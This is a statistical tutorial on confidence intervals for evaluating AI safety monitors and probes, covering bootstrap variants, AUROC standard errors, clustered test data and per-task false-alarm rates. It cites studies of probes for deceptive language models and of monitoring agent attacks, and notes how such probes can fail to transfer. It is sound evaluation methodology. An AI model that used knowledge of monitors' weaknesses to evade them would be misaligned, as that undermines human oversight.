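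Suppose the invented probe's AUROC has a standard error of 0.015 and the bootstrap values are roughly normal. If the team used 1,000 resamples, rerunning the program with another random seed would typically move each end of the interval by about 0.001. With 10,000 resamples, each end would move by about 0.0004. The standard error stays at 0.015 in both cases because only more conversations can reduce it.

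Older advice was to use about 1,000 resamples for a confidence interval. Hesterberg argues for more, on the grounds that computing is now cheap and two people who analyse the same data shouldn't get noticeably different answers. He asks for a 95% chance that the tail beyond an interval's end, nominally 2.5%, really holds between 2.25% and 2.75% of the full bootstrap distribution. For r resamples this requires

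$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.025 \times 0.975}{r}} \le 0.0025,$$

so r must be at least 14,982. He recommends 10,000 for routine use and more if a conclusion is borderline.

### Percentile, basic and BCa intervals

The interval in step 5 is the percentile interval. For recall, the team can calculate it without simulation, because the number of flagged conversations in a resample follows a binomial distribution with n = 100 and p = 0.90. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that distribution are 84 and 95, so the interval is 0.84 to 0.95. The Wilson interval, 0.826 to 0.945, is at least as good and requires a one-line formula instead of 10,000 resamples.

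The percentile interval correctly extends further below 0.90 than above it, but the asymmetry is too small because every resample comes from a population in which the recall is 0.90. If the true recall were 0.83, test results would vary more than the resamples do. Hesterberg estimates that a percentile interval for an average of skewed data makes only about a third of the correction needed for skewness.

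Some software offers a "basic" or "reverse percentile" interval, which flips the percentile interval around the observed value. For the invented recall of 0.90, it runs from 2 × 0.90 − 0.95 = 0.85 to 2 × 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.96. The interval now extends further above 0.90 than below it, when the upper side should be the shorter one. Hesterberg advises against using this interval in practice, which seems clearly right for metrics near their ceiling.

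The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, BCa for short, keeps the same bootstrap values but reads off different percentiles. It needs two numbers. The bias term z₀ depends on the share of bootstrap values that fall below the observed metric, converted to a normal quantile, so it is zero if exactly half do. The acceleration a measures skewness, and the program estimates it by leaving out one conversation at a time and seeing how much the metric changes. For a 95% interval, the lower percentile is

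$$\Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a\,(z_0 - 1.96)}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The upper percentile comes from the same expression with +1.96 in place of −1.96. When z₀ and a are both zero, these are the ordinary 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

For the invented recall, z₀ is about −0.04 and a is about −0.044, so BCa uses roughly the 1.2nd and 95.8th percentiles. The interval becomes 0.83 to 0.95, slightly closer to the Wilson interval. This calculation counts half of the resamples with a recall of exactly 0.90 as falling below it. These ties make up 13% of all resamples, and a program that treats them differently can shift the limits by about 0.01. The treatment of ties hardly matters for AUROC because it takes many more distinct values.

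### Resampling within each class or from the whole set

The procedure above draws harmful and harmless conversations separately, so every resample contains 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones. The alternative is to draw 1,100 conversations from the pooled test set. The number of harmful ones then varies between resamples, mostly from about 81 to 119.

A sensible default is to resample the way the team collected the data. If the team set out to collect 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, it should resample within each class. If it took 1,100 conversations at random from traffic and labelled them afterwards, pooled resampling imitates that process. When comparing two groups, Hesterberg would still fix the group sizes at their observed values, because they are known and the comparison should take them as given. This reasoning suits recall, FPR and AUROC, which don't depend on the mix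 of classes.

Precision and F1 depend on the class mix, so pooled resampling includes uncertainty about the mix in their intervals. This makes little difference in the invented test, where the standard error of precision is about 0.030 with pooled resampling and 0.028 with resampling within classes, and the standard error of F1 is 0.022 either way. Neither method accounts for a different class mix in deployment.

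When a test set has very few positives, some pooled resamples contain none, which leaves recall undefined. With three harmful conversations among 30, this happens in about 4% of resamples. Anglin excludes these resamples. Within-class resampling avoids the problem, but three positives are too few for any bootstrap to be of much use.

Dividing the data into smaller groups makes bootstrap standard errors less accurate. For an average, they are too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), where n is the size of the group from which the program draws. For 100 harmful conversations the factor is 0.995, so the error is negligible. Hesterberg describes a British government department's survey of welfare cheating whose sampling design had left two people in each stratum, so the bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √(1/2). A team that sorted 100 harmful conversations into fifty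 types of harm and resampled within each type would have the same problem.

### When the interval means what it appears to mean

The main assumption of the bootstrap is that the available data are a representative sample of the population of interest, and Berrar (2024) makes this the first step of the algorithm in *Introduction to the Non-Parametric Bootstrap*. For a monitor, the interval can support the claim reported with it only if this assumption and three other conditions hold.

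The resampling above never retrains the probe, so the claim has to be about the frozen probe. Other bootstrap methods do retrain. In the leave-one-out bootstrap that Berrar describes, each resample is used to train a model, which then classifies the examples left out of that resample. A resample contains on average only about 63% of the distinct examples, so these models have less to learn from and the method tends to overestimate the error. It also estimates the performance of a training procedure, not of one existing probe. Anyone reporting "bootstrap intervals" should say which kind they used.

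The bootstrap requires test conversations that played no part in building the probe. If the team resamples the examples it trained on, the interval will surround a figure that is too high. The same problem arises less obviously when someone uses the test set to pick the layer, the threshold or the best of thirty probes. The chosen probe's score is then biased upwards, and so is the interval, because the resampled scores centre on that score. The interval includes the uncertainty from such choices only if the program repeats them inside each resample.

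The bootstrap must resample independent units, and five paraphrases of one scenario are not independent. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* studied repeated diagnostic tests on the same subjects and found that the ordinary bootstrap for AUROC works only when differences between subjects have a negligible effect. The solution is to resample whole groups, such as all five paraphrases of a scenario together.

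Finally, the conversations must represent the population the claim is about. For example, in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to detect deception in Google's Gemma 3 models, using factual questions that a system prompt told the model to answer either honestly or falsely. On held-out questions of this kind, the probe for the largest model had an AUROC of 1.000, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.999 to 1.0 from 10,000 resamples. Its AUROC was only 0.460 on role-played deception, and 0.147 on examples in which the model's answer contradicted its own estimated belief. An AUROC of 0.147 means the probe usually ranked an honest example as more deceptive than a deceptive one.

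The interval of 0.999 to 1.0 may be valid for new questions under those system prompts, but even there the probe may not be detecting deception. In between 29% and 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie, and Kumar found nearly the same AUROC with and without these examples. He points out that the probe could be responding to the prompt rather than to any lie that follows it. Resampling could not have revealed this, because every resample contains the same kinds of prompts and the same labels.

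### The objection that a benchmark is not a random sample

Someone could fairly object that the fourth condition almost never holds. Researchers write benchmark items by hand, generate them with a language model, or take them from convenient sources. Nobody draws them at random from a list of all harmful conversations, and no such list exists. On this view, there is no population and so no sampling error to estimate, and a confidence interval on a benchmark score is a category mistake.

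The objection is correct when a claim is only about the labelled texts. Anglin asks researchers to decide whether those texts are a sample of what the classifier will handle or all of it. If a historian wants to classify one archive and has labelled every document in it, the classifier's recall on that archive needs no error bar for sampling. A benchmark score can be read in the same way, and 0.90 is then the exact share of these 100 conversations that the probe flagged.

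People usually quote a monitor's recall because they expect it to flag conversations outside the benchmark, so the choice of these 100 items is a source of error. The process that produced them, such as a set of templates, a group of writers or a prompted model, could have produced a different 100. The bootstrap interval is about recall on the larger supply of items that this process could produce. A careful author will describe that population narrowly, because it does not cover all harmful conversations.

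The reply has limits. If the benchmark's writers filled quotas for ten types of harm, a second batch would resemble the first more closely than simple resampling assumes, and the interval could be somewhat too wide. If they wrote many items around a few ideas, it could be far too narrow. The interval also doesn't account for the difference between benchmark items and real traffic, which may be the bigger problem, as Kumar's transfer results suggest. The objection is therefore a good reason not to present the interval as a range for deployment performance, but not a good reason to omit it, because recall on the benchmark could still change by several percentage points with another batch from the same writers.

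### AUROC as a ranking of pairs

The bootstrap is most useful for metrics like AUROC, where each conversation is used in many comparisons. AUROC also has two well-known formulas for its standard error, and computing at least one of them is a useful check on the bootstrap program.

The DeLong method starts from the individual conversations. For each harmful conversation, compute the share of harmless ones that score below it. For each harmless conversation, compute the share of harmful ones that score above it. (Ties count half.) Both sets of shares have the AUROC as their average. If s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, then

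$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{s_+^2}{n_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{n_-}.$$

In the invented test, suppose the shares for the 100 harmful conversations have a standard deviation of 0.15. These conversations alone contribute a standard error of 0.15/√100 = 0.015. The statistics package Stata uses this method by default in its ROC analysis command, *roctab*.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave a formula that needs only the AUROC, θ, and the two sample sizes:

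$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_+-1)(Q_1-\theta^2) + (n_--1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_+ n_-}.$$

With only the first term in the numerator, this would be the binomial formula for n₊n₋ independent pairs. The other two terms are there because pairs overlap. Q₁ is the probability that two random harmful conversations both score above the same random harmless one, and Q₂ is the probability that one random harmful conversation scores above two random harmless ones. If the pairs were independent, both would equal θ². To avoid having to estimate them from the data, Hanley and McNeil assumed that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, which gives

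$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

For θ = 0.95, Q₁ is 0.9048, Q₂ is 0.9256 and θ² is 0.9025. The standard error is 0.0153 with 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations, and 0.0152 with 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless conversations. The extra 9,000 harmless conversations barely reduce the standard error because the 100 harmful ones limit the precision.

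The shortcut depends on the assumed distribution of the scores. Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave similar standard errors, with the exponential one being slightly more cautious. That is roughly true when the two classes are the same size, but with unequal classes the standard errors can differ a lot, as the table shows for an AUROC of 0.95. The last column applies the same general formula to normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes.

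| Harmful | Harmless | SE, exponential scores | SE, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0160 | 0.0140 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0153 | 0.0103 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0152 | 0.0099 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.0109 | 0.0076 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0058 |

The scarce class determines the precision in both columns. For the invented test, the Hanley–McNeil shortcut gives a standard error about 50% larger than normally distributed scores would, so a bootstrap standard error of 0.010 next to a Hanley–McNeil value of 0.015 is not necessarily a bug. DeLong uses the actual scores and should agree closely with the bootstrap, so a large gap between those two suggests a mistake. A common one is resampling pairs instead of conversations.

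A standard error alone gives a symmetric interval, here 0.95 ± 0.030 with the Hanley–McNeil standard error. When the AUROC is near 1, its sampling distribution has a longer tail towards 0.5, which Hanley and McNeil confirmed by simulation. In their example, a radiologist's ratings of 109 brain scans, the AUROC was 0.905 and the symmetric interval was 0.845 to 0.965. They found that about 100 independent pairs would give the same standard error, and looked up the exact binomial limits for 100 trials, which were 0.824 and 0.951.

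The same method works with the Wilson formula. The equivalent number of independent pairs is θ(1 − θ)/SE², which for the invented test is 0.0475/0.000234, or about 203. With n = 203, the Wilson interval for 0.95 is 0.911 to 0.973, compared with 0.920 to 0.980 for the symmetric interval.

Symmetric intervals for AUROC also tend to be too narrow for small test sets. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* compared several methods by simulation. With a sample size of 40 and a true AUROC of 0.9, three standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 90% of the time, and coverage fell further as the AUROC rose or the sample shrank. A Wilson-type interval had close to 95% coverage at an AUROC of 0.9, but this dropped to 92% at lower values.

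### Perfect scores and small samples

If a probe catches all 30 harmful conversations in the test set, there are no misses to resample, so all 10,000 recalls are 1 and the bootstrap interval is [1, 1]. BCa can't fix this, because leaving out one conversation never changes the recall, which makes the acceleration zero divided by zero.

AUROC has the same problem when every positive scores above every negative. Every resample then has an AUROC of 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The DeLong and Hanley–McNeil standard errors are also zero, so these usual checks fail too. Kumar reports a result of this kind for the largest Gemma model, whose probe had an AUROC of 1.000 with an interval of [1.000, 1.000] on the 247 test examples he classed as verified.

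Matching each harmful conversation with a different harmless one still gives a rough lower limit on the AUROC. If the conversations are independent, so are the pairs, and the probability that each pair is ranked correctly equals the AUROC. With 100 harmful conversations, perfect separation means 100 correct pairs, for which the lower Wilson limit is 0.963. If about half of Kumar's 247 examples were deceptive, there would be 123 pairs and a lower limit of 0.97. This limit is cautious because it discards most of the comparisons, but it is much more informative than [1, 1].

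With small samples, the zero-width interval occurs often enough to make coverage poor. Anglin tested percentile intervals in the same simulations as the Wald and Wilson intervals, using 2,000 resamples for each. At a true proportion of 0.95, coverage was 66% with 20 examples and 38% with 10, about as bad as Wald and for the same reason. Intervals that missed the true value were usually entirely above it, which made the classifier look better than it was. BCa was more reliable, but its coverage was still poor below about 50 examples at a true proportion of 0.9, and below about 75 at 0.95.

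Percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow when samples are small. For this reason, Hesterberg calls it backward to believe, as many people do, that the bootstrap is for small samples and textbook formulas are for large ones.

Anglin corrects the bootstrap by adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. Each resample then contains n + 2 examples, and some include the invented failure even if the classifier made no real mistakes. In her simulations, this kept coverage at or above about 95% for every proportion and sample size she tested. The Agresti–Coull interval is similar but adds about two of each.

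Adding two invented successes and two invented failures is too many for the bootstrap. With 15 examples and a true recall of 0.95, the interval contains 0.95 only if the probe misses at most one example, which happens 83% of the time, because two misses lower the upper limit to 0.947. With one invented success and one invented failure, the interval still contains 0.95 after two misses, and coverage is 96%.

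The table compares the methods on the invented recall and on a perfect score.

| 95% interval | Recall, 90 of 100 | Recall, 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0.826–0.945 | 0.886–1 |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0.84–0.95 | 1–1 |
| Basic bootstrap | 0.85–0.96 | 1–1 |
| BCa bootstrap | 0.83–0.95 | undefined |
| Percentile bootstrap, one success and one failure added | 0.83–0.95 | 0.91–1 |

For recall and FPR on independent examples, the bootstrap is no better than the Wilson interval, and the plain bootstrap is worse in the cases that matter most for monitors.

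### Intervals for F1

A repaired bootstrap is more useful for F1. On the invented test, the percentile interval for F1 is about 0.85 to 0.94, close to the delta method's 0.856 to 0.944.

Anglin also measured coverage for F1 in simulated populations where 10% of the texts were positive. She varied true precision and recall from 0.5 to 0.95 and drew 1,000 samples for each combination of precision, recall and sample size. With 30 to 100 texts, the plain percentile interval rarely reached even 90% coverage, which isn't surprising, since 30 texts contain about three positives. Coverage was often below 95% with 100 to 300 texts too, and many published test sets with a rare positive class are no larger than that. Adding one invented example to each of the four cells of the confusion matrix brought coverage to about 95% in almost all conditions.

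Anglin recommends this bootstrap partly because she considers that no analytic interval for F1 is readily available. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) had in fact proposed two, both based on the score test behind the Wilson interval. One of them inverts the score test for F1 directly. An indirect route is easier to follow. Ignore the true negatives, which don't enter F1, and let J be the share of the remaining examples that are true positives:

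$$J = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

J, unlike F1, counts each example once, so it is an ordinary proportion and the Wilson formula applies. F1 rises whenever J rises, so the limits for J can be converted into limits for F1. In the invented test, J is 90/110, or 0.818, with a Wilson interval of 0.736 to 0.879, which gives an interval of 0.848 to 0.936 for F1. If a probe caught 30 of 30 harmful conversations without a false alarm, the lower limit would be 0.886 for J and 0.940 for F1. The plain bootstrap would return [1, 1] for the same results.

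*Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* reports better coverage for both Wilson methods than for the Wald and Clopper–Pearson methods, and recommends the Wilson methods for test sets of up to 100 examples. They seem simpler than the bootstrap for a single F1 on independent examples. The bootstrap with added counts is more convenient for an F1 averaged over several classes, because that average no longer reduces to one proportion.

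## Test examples that are not independent

The Wilson formula and the ordinary bootstrap both treat test examples as independent. Suppose the team's 100 harmful conversations are 20 scenarios, each written five ways. A probe that misses one version of a scenario will probably miss some of the others, so the 100 results contain less information than 100 unrelated conversations would give. Each group of related examples is called a cluster.

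Clusters are common in tests of monitors. Many probes score every token, and neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Turns of one dialogue share a user and a topic. Benchmark writers turn a few ideas into many items by rewording or translating them, and researchers often sample several replies to each prompt. In each case, the dataset has more rows than independent observations.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

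The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

Each scenario has its own recall, the share of all its possible paraphrases that the probe would flag. For recall, σ_b² is the variance of these values across scenarios, and σ_w² is the average variance of a flagged-or-missed result within a scenario. With an overall recall of 0.90, the two variances add up to 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. If ρ is 0.3, σ_b² is 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027, so the scenarios' recalls have a standard deviation of about 0.16.

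The effect on the standard error follows from adding up covariances. Each of the n results has variance σ², and with B results per cluster it has B − 1 companions, each with covariance ρσ². The variance of the average is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + \rho(B-1)\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would be equally informative. For the invented test, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so the effective sample size of the 100 conversations is about 45. Using n = 45 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for recall from [0.83, 0.94] to [0.78, 0.96].

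The team can estimate ρ from how the ten misses are distributed across the scenarios. If each miss falls in a different scenario, the estimate is slightly below zero. If the probe misses all five versions of two scenarios and nothing else, ρ is 1 and the test effectively contains only 20 observations. A pattern in between, such as three misses in each of two scenarios, two in another, and one in each of two more, gives an estimate of about 0.3.

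Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that doesn't need ρ. Subtract the overall average from every score, and let D_c be the sum of these differences in cluster c. Apart from a negligible correction, the formula is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}.$$

The calculation adds up the misses in each scenario before squaring, so misses in the same scenario raise the standard error more than misses in different scenarios. For the in-between pattern, the standard error rises from 0.030 to 0.044. The team can divide 0.09 by 0.044² to get an effective sample size of about 47, and use that in the Wilson formula. It shouldn't plot 0.90 ± 1.96 × 0.044, because that is a Wald interval again.

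A ρ of 0.3 seems plausible for the invented test. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. This implies a ρ of about 0.28, and translations are a lot like paraphrases. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, where about 16 questions share a passage, and 1.10 on RACE-H, where about three do. But these figures describe whether language models answer correctly, and a probe's errors could be more or less clustered.

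### The correction for few clusters

An estimate of ρ from 20 scenarios is itself uncertain. Anglin allows for this by replacing the normal multiplier z with one from the t distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters m. The effective sample becomes

$$n^* = \frac{n}{1+\rho(B-1)}\left(\frac{z}{t_{m-1}}\right)^2.$$

For 20 scenarios, t is 2.09, so the effective sample size falls from 45 to 40 and the interval becomes [0.77, 0.96]. With only five scenarios, t would be 2.78, which would halve the effective sample size. The table shows the effect of ρ when 100 conversations come from 20 scenarios and observed recall is 0.90.

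| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Wilson interval | With the t correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.83–0.94 | 0.82–0.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 71 | 0.81–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 45 | 0.78–0.96 | 0.77–0.96 |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 29 | 0.74–0.97 | 0.73–0.97 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 20 | 0.70–0.97 | 0.68–0.97 |

If the probe catches all 100 paraphrases, the team can't estimate ρ because there is no variance to divide between and within scenarios. The cautious choice is to set ρ to 1, which makes the effective sample size equal to the number of scenarios. The lower Wilson limit is then 0.84, compared with 0.96 for 100 independent conversations.

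Correlation within clusters reduces the effective sample size by a larger factor when the clusters are larger. If a token-level probe scores 500 tokens in each of 100 conversations, and the results for any two tokens in a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the 50,000 results give about as much precision as 332 independent ones. Adding more tokens per conversation could never raise this above 100/0.3, or about 333.

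### Resampling whole scenarios

Metrics like F1 and AUROC need a bootstrap that respects the clusters. The cluster bootstrap resamples scenarios instead of conversations:

1. Store the frozen probe's score for every conversation, with its label and its scenario.
2. Draw 20 scenarios at random, with replacement, from the 20 in the test.
3. Keep all five paraphrases of each scenario drawn. A scenario drawn twice contributes ten conversations.
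4. Compute the metric, repeat many times, and take percentiles as before.

The hierarchical bootstrap adds a step between 3 and 4. Within each scenario drawn, it draws five paraphrases with replacement from that scenario's five.

For AUROC and F1, the program also has to resample the harmless conversations by cluster. If the benchmark pairs each harmful scenario with a harmless variant, the two belong to the same cluster and the program should draw them together.

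With the in-between pattern of misses, the cluster bootstrap gives a percentile interval of about 0.81 to 0.98. This is wider than the ordinary bootstrap's 0.84 to 0.95, but both limits are still more favorable to the classifier than those of the adjusted Wilson interval. Anglin's fix for the ordinary bootstrap can also be applied here by adding one invented scenario, containing one success and one failure, before resampling.

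The hierarchical bootstrap gives wider intervals because it counts some of the variation twice. A scenario's observed recall already varies with which five paraphrases someone wrote, and resampling the paraphrases adds most of that variation again. In the invented test this makes the standard error about 12% larger.

### How badly the ordinary intervals fail

Anglin tested these methods on a simulated population of 2,000 people who had each written 60 texts. The classifier's accuracy per person had a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so ρ was only about 0.1. She drew samples of 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of people.

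The unadjusted Agresti–Coull interval works well on independent data, but with 30 texts per person it contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Coverage fell this low even with a modest ρ because the clusters were large. The table shows coverage with 20 people and about 30 texts each. Both bootstraps in the table include the invented person.

| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull with effective sample size | 93.0% |
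| The same with the t correction | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 94.7% |

Coverage suffered much less with three texts per person. The ordinary bootstrap averaged about 92% even with its added counts, the cluster bootstrap was close to 95%, and the hierarchical bootstrap was consistently above 95%. Anglin therefore recommends the cluster bootstrap for clusters of about three. For larger clusters, she recommends the adjusted analytic intervals, or the hierarchical bootstrap where no formula is available. The hierarchical bootstrap's good result at 30 texts may be partly a coincidence, because a cluster percentile interval is roughly 9% too narrow with 20 people, and redrawing the texts happens to widen it by about 10%. Her nested coverage simulations also used only one level of performance and one ρ, so her recommendation is only a reasonable default.

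Related texts lower the coverage of unadjusted intervals only if they are drawn as a group. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts directly at random from the whole population, the unadjusted intervals had about 95% coverage across a range of ρ, even though some people contributed several texts.

D'Oro and colleagues simulated a deeper hierarchy, calibrated on their tests of agents that operate mobile apps. Each app has several scenarios, each scenario runs in several configurations (different stored data, visual themes and starting screens), and the agent attempts each configuration several times. When the bootstrap resampled only the attempts, its intervals contained the true overall score 17% of the time. Resampling configurations as well raised this coverage to 56%, and resampling scenarios too raised it to 95%.

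The gap can be just as large in real data. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) used strategic games to measure how many steps of "I think that you think" reasoning four language models could follow. Each model played 20 times in each combination of game, condition and depth. Because repeated trials shared a prompt, Zhang and Sarkar computed a cluster bootstrap over whole combinations alongside their Wilson intervals. The cluster intervals were wider than the Wilson intervals by a median of 4.1 times across the four per-model estimates, and by 7.6 times for the estimate pooled across models.

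If all 20 trials in each combination had given the same result, the ratio would have been about √20, or 4.5. The actual ratio of 4.1 means that repeating a trial added very little information about overall accuracy. Zhang and Sarkar chose the games and depths by design, but resampling them treats them as random draws from a larger set of games and depths. That makes sense for a claim about strategic reasoning in general, but the cluster interval is too wide for a claim about these particular combinations, because the differences between them are then not sampling error.

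### Why more replies cannot replace more prompts

Repeated generations are the cheapest way to get more rows. Suppose the monitored model answers each of N harmful prompts R times, the probe reads each reply, and the team averages the results. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write the variance of such an average as

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right).$$

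More replies shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. With the invented values of 0.027 and 0.063, the standard errors are:

| Prompts | Replies per prompt | Total replies | Standard error of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.009 |

Ten thousand replies to 100 prompts are worth about as much as one reply to each of 300 prompts. (If the probe reads only the prompt, its score is the same every time, and repetition adds nothing about how often it flags these prompts.)

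Repetition helps more when the results for a single prompt vary more. In Miller's hypothetical benchmark, where the questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, unlimited repetition would remove two thirds of the variance. Zhou and colleagues measured this variability in 16 language models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. About 80% of problems had the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs. Unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. They used a sampling temperature of 0.3, which gives fairly little randomness in the output, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

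Wilson intervals computed as if all 495 runs of a model were independent were about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. They were about twice as wide as they should be for a claim about these exact 99 problems, where the only uncertainty comes from the runs and the variance is σ_w²/(NR).

Repetition is still useful when new prompts are expensive. If c_p is the cost of a new labelled prompt and c_g the cost of one reply, Zhou and colleagues show that the variance for a given budget is lowest at

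$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

If a new prompt costs the invented team 20 times as much as a reply, the team should generate about seven replies per prompt. A team also can't estimate σ_w² and σ_b² without at least two replies to some prompts. Zhou and colleagues consider estimating these variances a better reason to repeat runs on their benchmark than improving precision.

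The same limit applies when a language model labels the same example many times. The effective number of ratings can't exceed 1/ρ, however many one collects. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of one item provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### Alarms per row and alarms per task

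So far the clusters have changed only the width of the interval. They can also change the quantity that the interval should be about.

An operator who reviews alarms cares how many harmless tasks get interrupted, and a monitor may have several chances to interrupt each one. Gao works out the consequence. If a harmless task contains n opportunities for a false alarm, each with probability p, and they are independent, the probability of at least one is

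$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each row has a 5% false-alarm rate and the rows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task is 40.1% with ten rows and 64.2% with twenty. Without independence, this task rate depends on how often the alarms occur together. For n rows with a false-alarm rate of p each, it ranges from p, if the alarms always occur together, to np (or 1, if that is smaller), if they never do. With ten rows at 5%, the range is 5% to 50%. To guarantee a task rate of at most 5% for ten rows under any dependence, the row rate must be at most 0.5%.

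Strong correlation between alarms increases the standard error and widens the interval for the row rate, but it also concentrates the false alarms in fewer tasks.

Suppose the invented team's 1,000 harmless conversations come from 100 tasks with ten conversations each. Ten false alarms give a row-level FPR of 1%, however they are spread across tasks. The task-level rate, meaning the share of tasks with at least one false alarm, is 1% if all ten fall in one task (Wilson interval 0.2% to 5.4%) and 10% if they fall in ten different tasks (5.5% to 17.4%). The row-level confusion matrix is the same in both cases, and Gao points out that more row-level test data can't fix a wrongly chosen unit.

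The claim should therefore state the unit, as in "the monitor raises at least one alarm in 10% of harmless ten-conversation tasks". Recall needs a stated unit too, because a monitor with several chances to catch an attack is more likely to detect it. Reporting recall per task but false alarms per row makes the monitor look better than it is, because this counts its extra chances to catch an attack but not its extra chances to raise a false alarm.

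Choosing a unit requires judgement about how the system will be deployed. In Gao's AgentDojo experiment, 602 monitored moments came from 82 security cases. The main analysis treats each case, with its ten planned attempts, as one unit, so the bootstrap resamples whole cases. This suits a system that may retry a task. Gao states that it doesn't describe a system that makes a single attempt, or one that stops at the first alarm and so never makes the later attempts.

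### Averages over a handful of datasets

Papers on probes often describe an average over several test datasets as performance on unfamiliar data. The conversations are then clustered by dataset, and there may be only five clusters.

A probe might have AUROCs of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.80 on five datasets, each with a standard error of 0.01. The average is 0.91. If the claim is about these five datasets, the standard error of the average is 0.01/√5, or 0.0045, and the 95% interval is 0.90 to 0.92. If the claim is about the average over all datasets of this kind, the standard error comes from the spread between datasets. The five AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.067, so the standard error is 0.067/√5, or 0.030. With four degrees of freedom, the t multiplier is 2.78, and the 95% interval is 0.83 to 0.99.

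Labelling more conversations in each dataset would narrow only the 0.90 to 0.92 interval. The width of the other interval depends almost entirely on the number of datasets, just as the interval for recall depended on the number of prompts. Predicting the result on one new dataset requires a third interval, which would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1 under the same normal approximation.

The bootstrap works poorly with only five datasets. Resampling them with replacement can produce only 126 different combinations, and the resulting standard error is about 11% too small (a factor of √(4/5)).

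D'Oro and colleagues, by contrast, averaged the success rates of their 15 apps without resampling the apps, reasoning that these were a curated set and not a random sample. This is a legitimate choice, but the interval then covers new scenarios within those 15 apps and not other apps. Nor does an interval cover changes to other choices that stay fixed throughout a test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that averaging over items, prompt wordings and repetitions reduces their contribution to the error, but the effect of a fixed model, temperature or scoring method remains until someone varies that choice.

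Researchers usually pick datasets because they are available, well known or likely to work, so even the wide interval is probably too optimistic. Kumar's deception probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on one kind of data and 0.147 on another, which shows how far results on a new dataset can be from those on familiar ones. With so few datasets, it seems best to report each result with its own interval for new examples from that dataset, and to use the average only for claims about the datasets tested.

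## Spread across cross-validation folds and training runs

The intervals so far apply to a single trained probe. A researcher who wants to know how well a type of probe works, or whether a retrained version will perform as well as the current one, has to train more than once. The error bars then usually come from the spread of scores across cross-validation folds or random seeds. These error bars are easy to compute, but researchers often draw stronger conclusions from them than they support.

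### What fold spread contains

Suppose the invented team has another 1,100 labelled conversations for training, again 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless, and runs a five-fold cross-validation on them:

1. Divide the conversations at random into five folds, each with 20 harmful and 200 harmless ones.
2. Train a probe on four of the folds and compute its AUROC on the fifth.
3. Repeat until every fold has been the test fold once.
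4. Average the five AUROCs.

The AUROCs are 0.93, 0.95, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97. Their mean is 0.95, and their standard deviation, the fold spread, is 0.016.

It is tempting to conclude that retraining typically changes the probe's AUROC by about 0.016. But each AUROC comes from a fold with only 20 harmful conversations, so the five values would differ even if the probes were equally good. If we ignore the dependence between folds for the moment, then on average

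$$(\text{fold spread})^2 \approx \text{variance of the probes' true AUROCs} + \text{test-sampling variance in one fold}.$$

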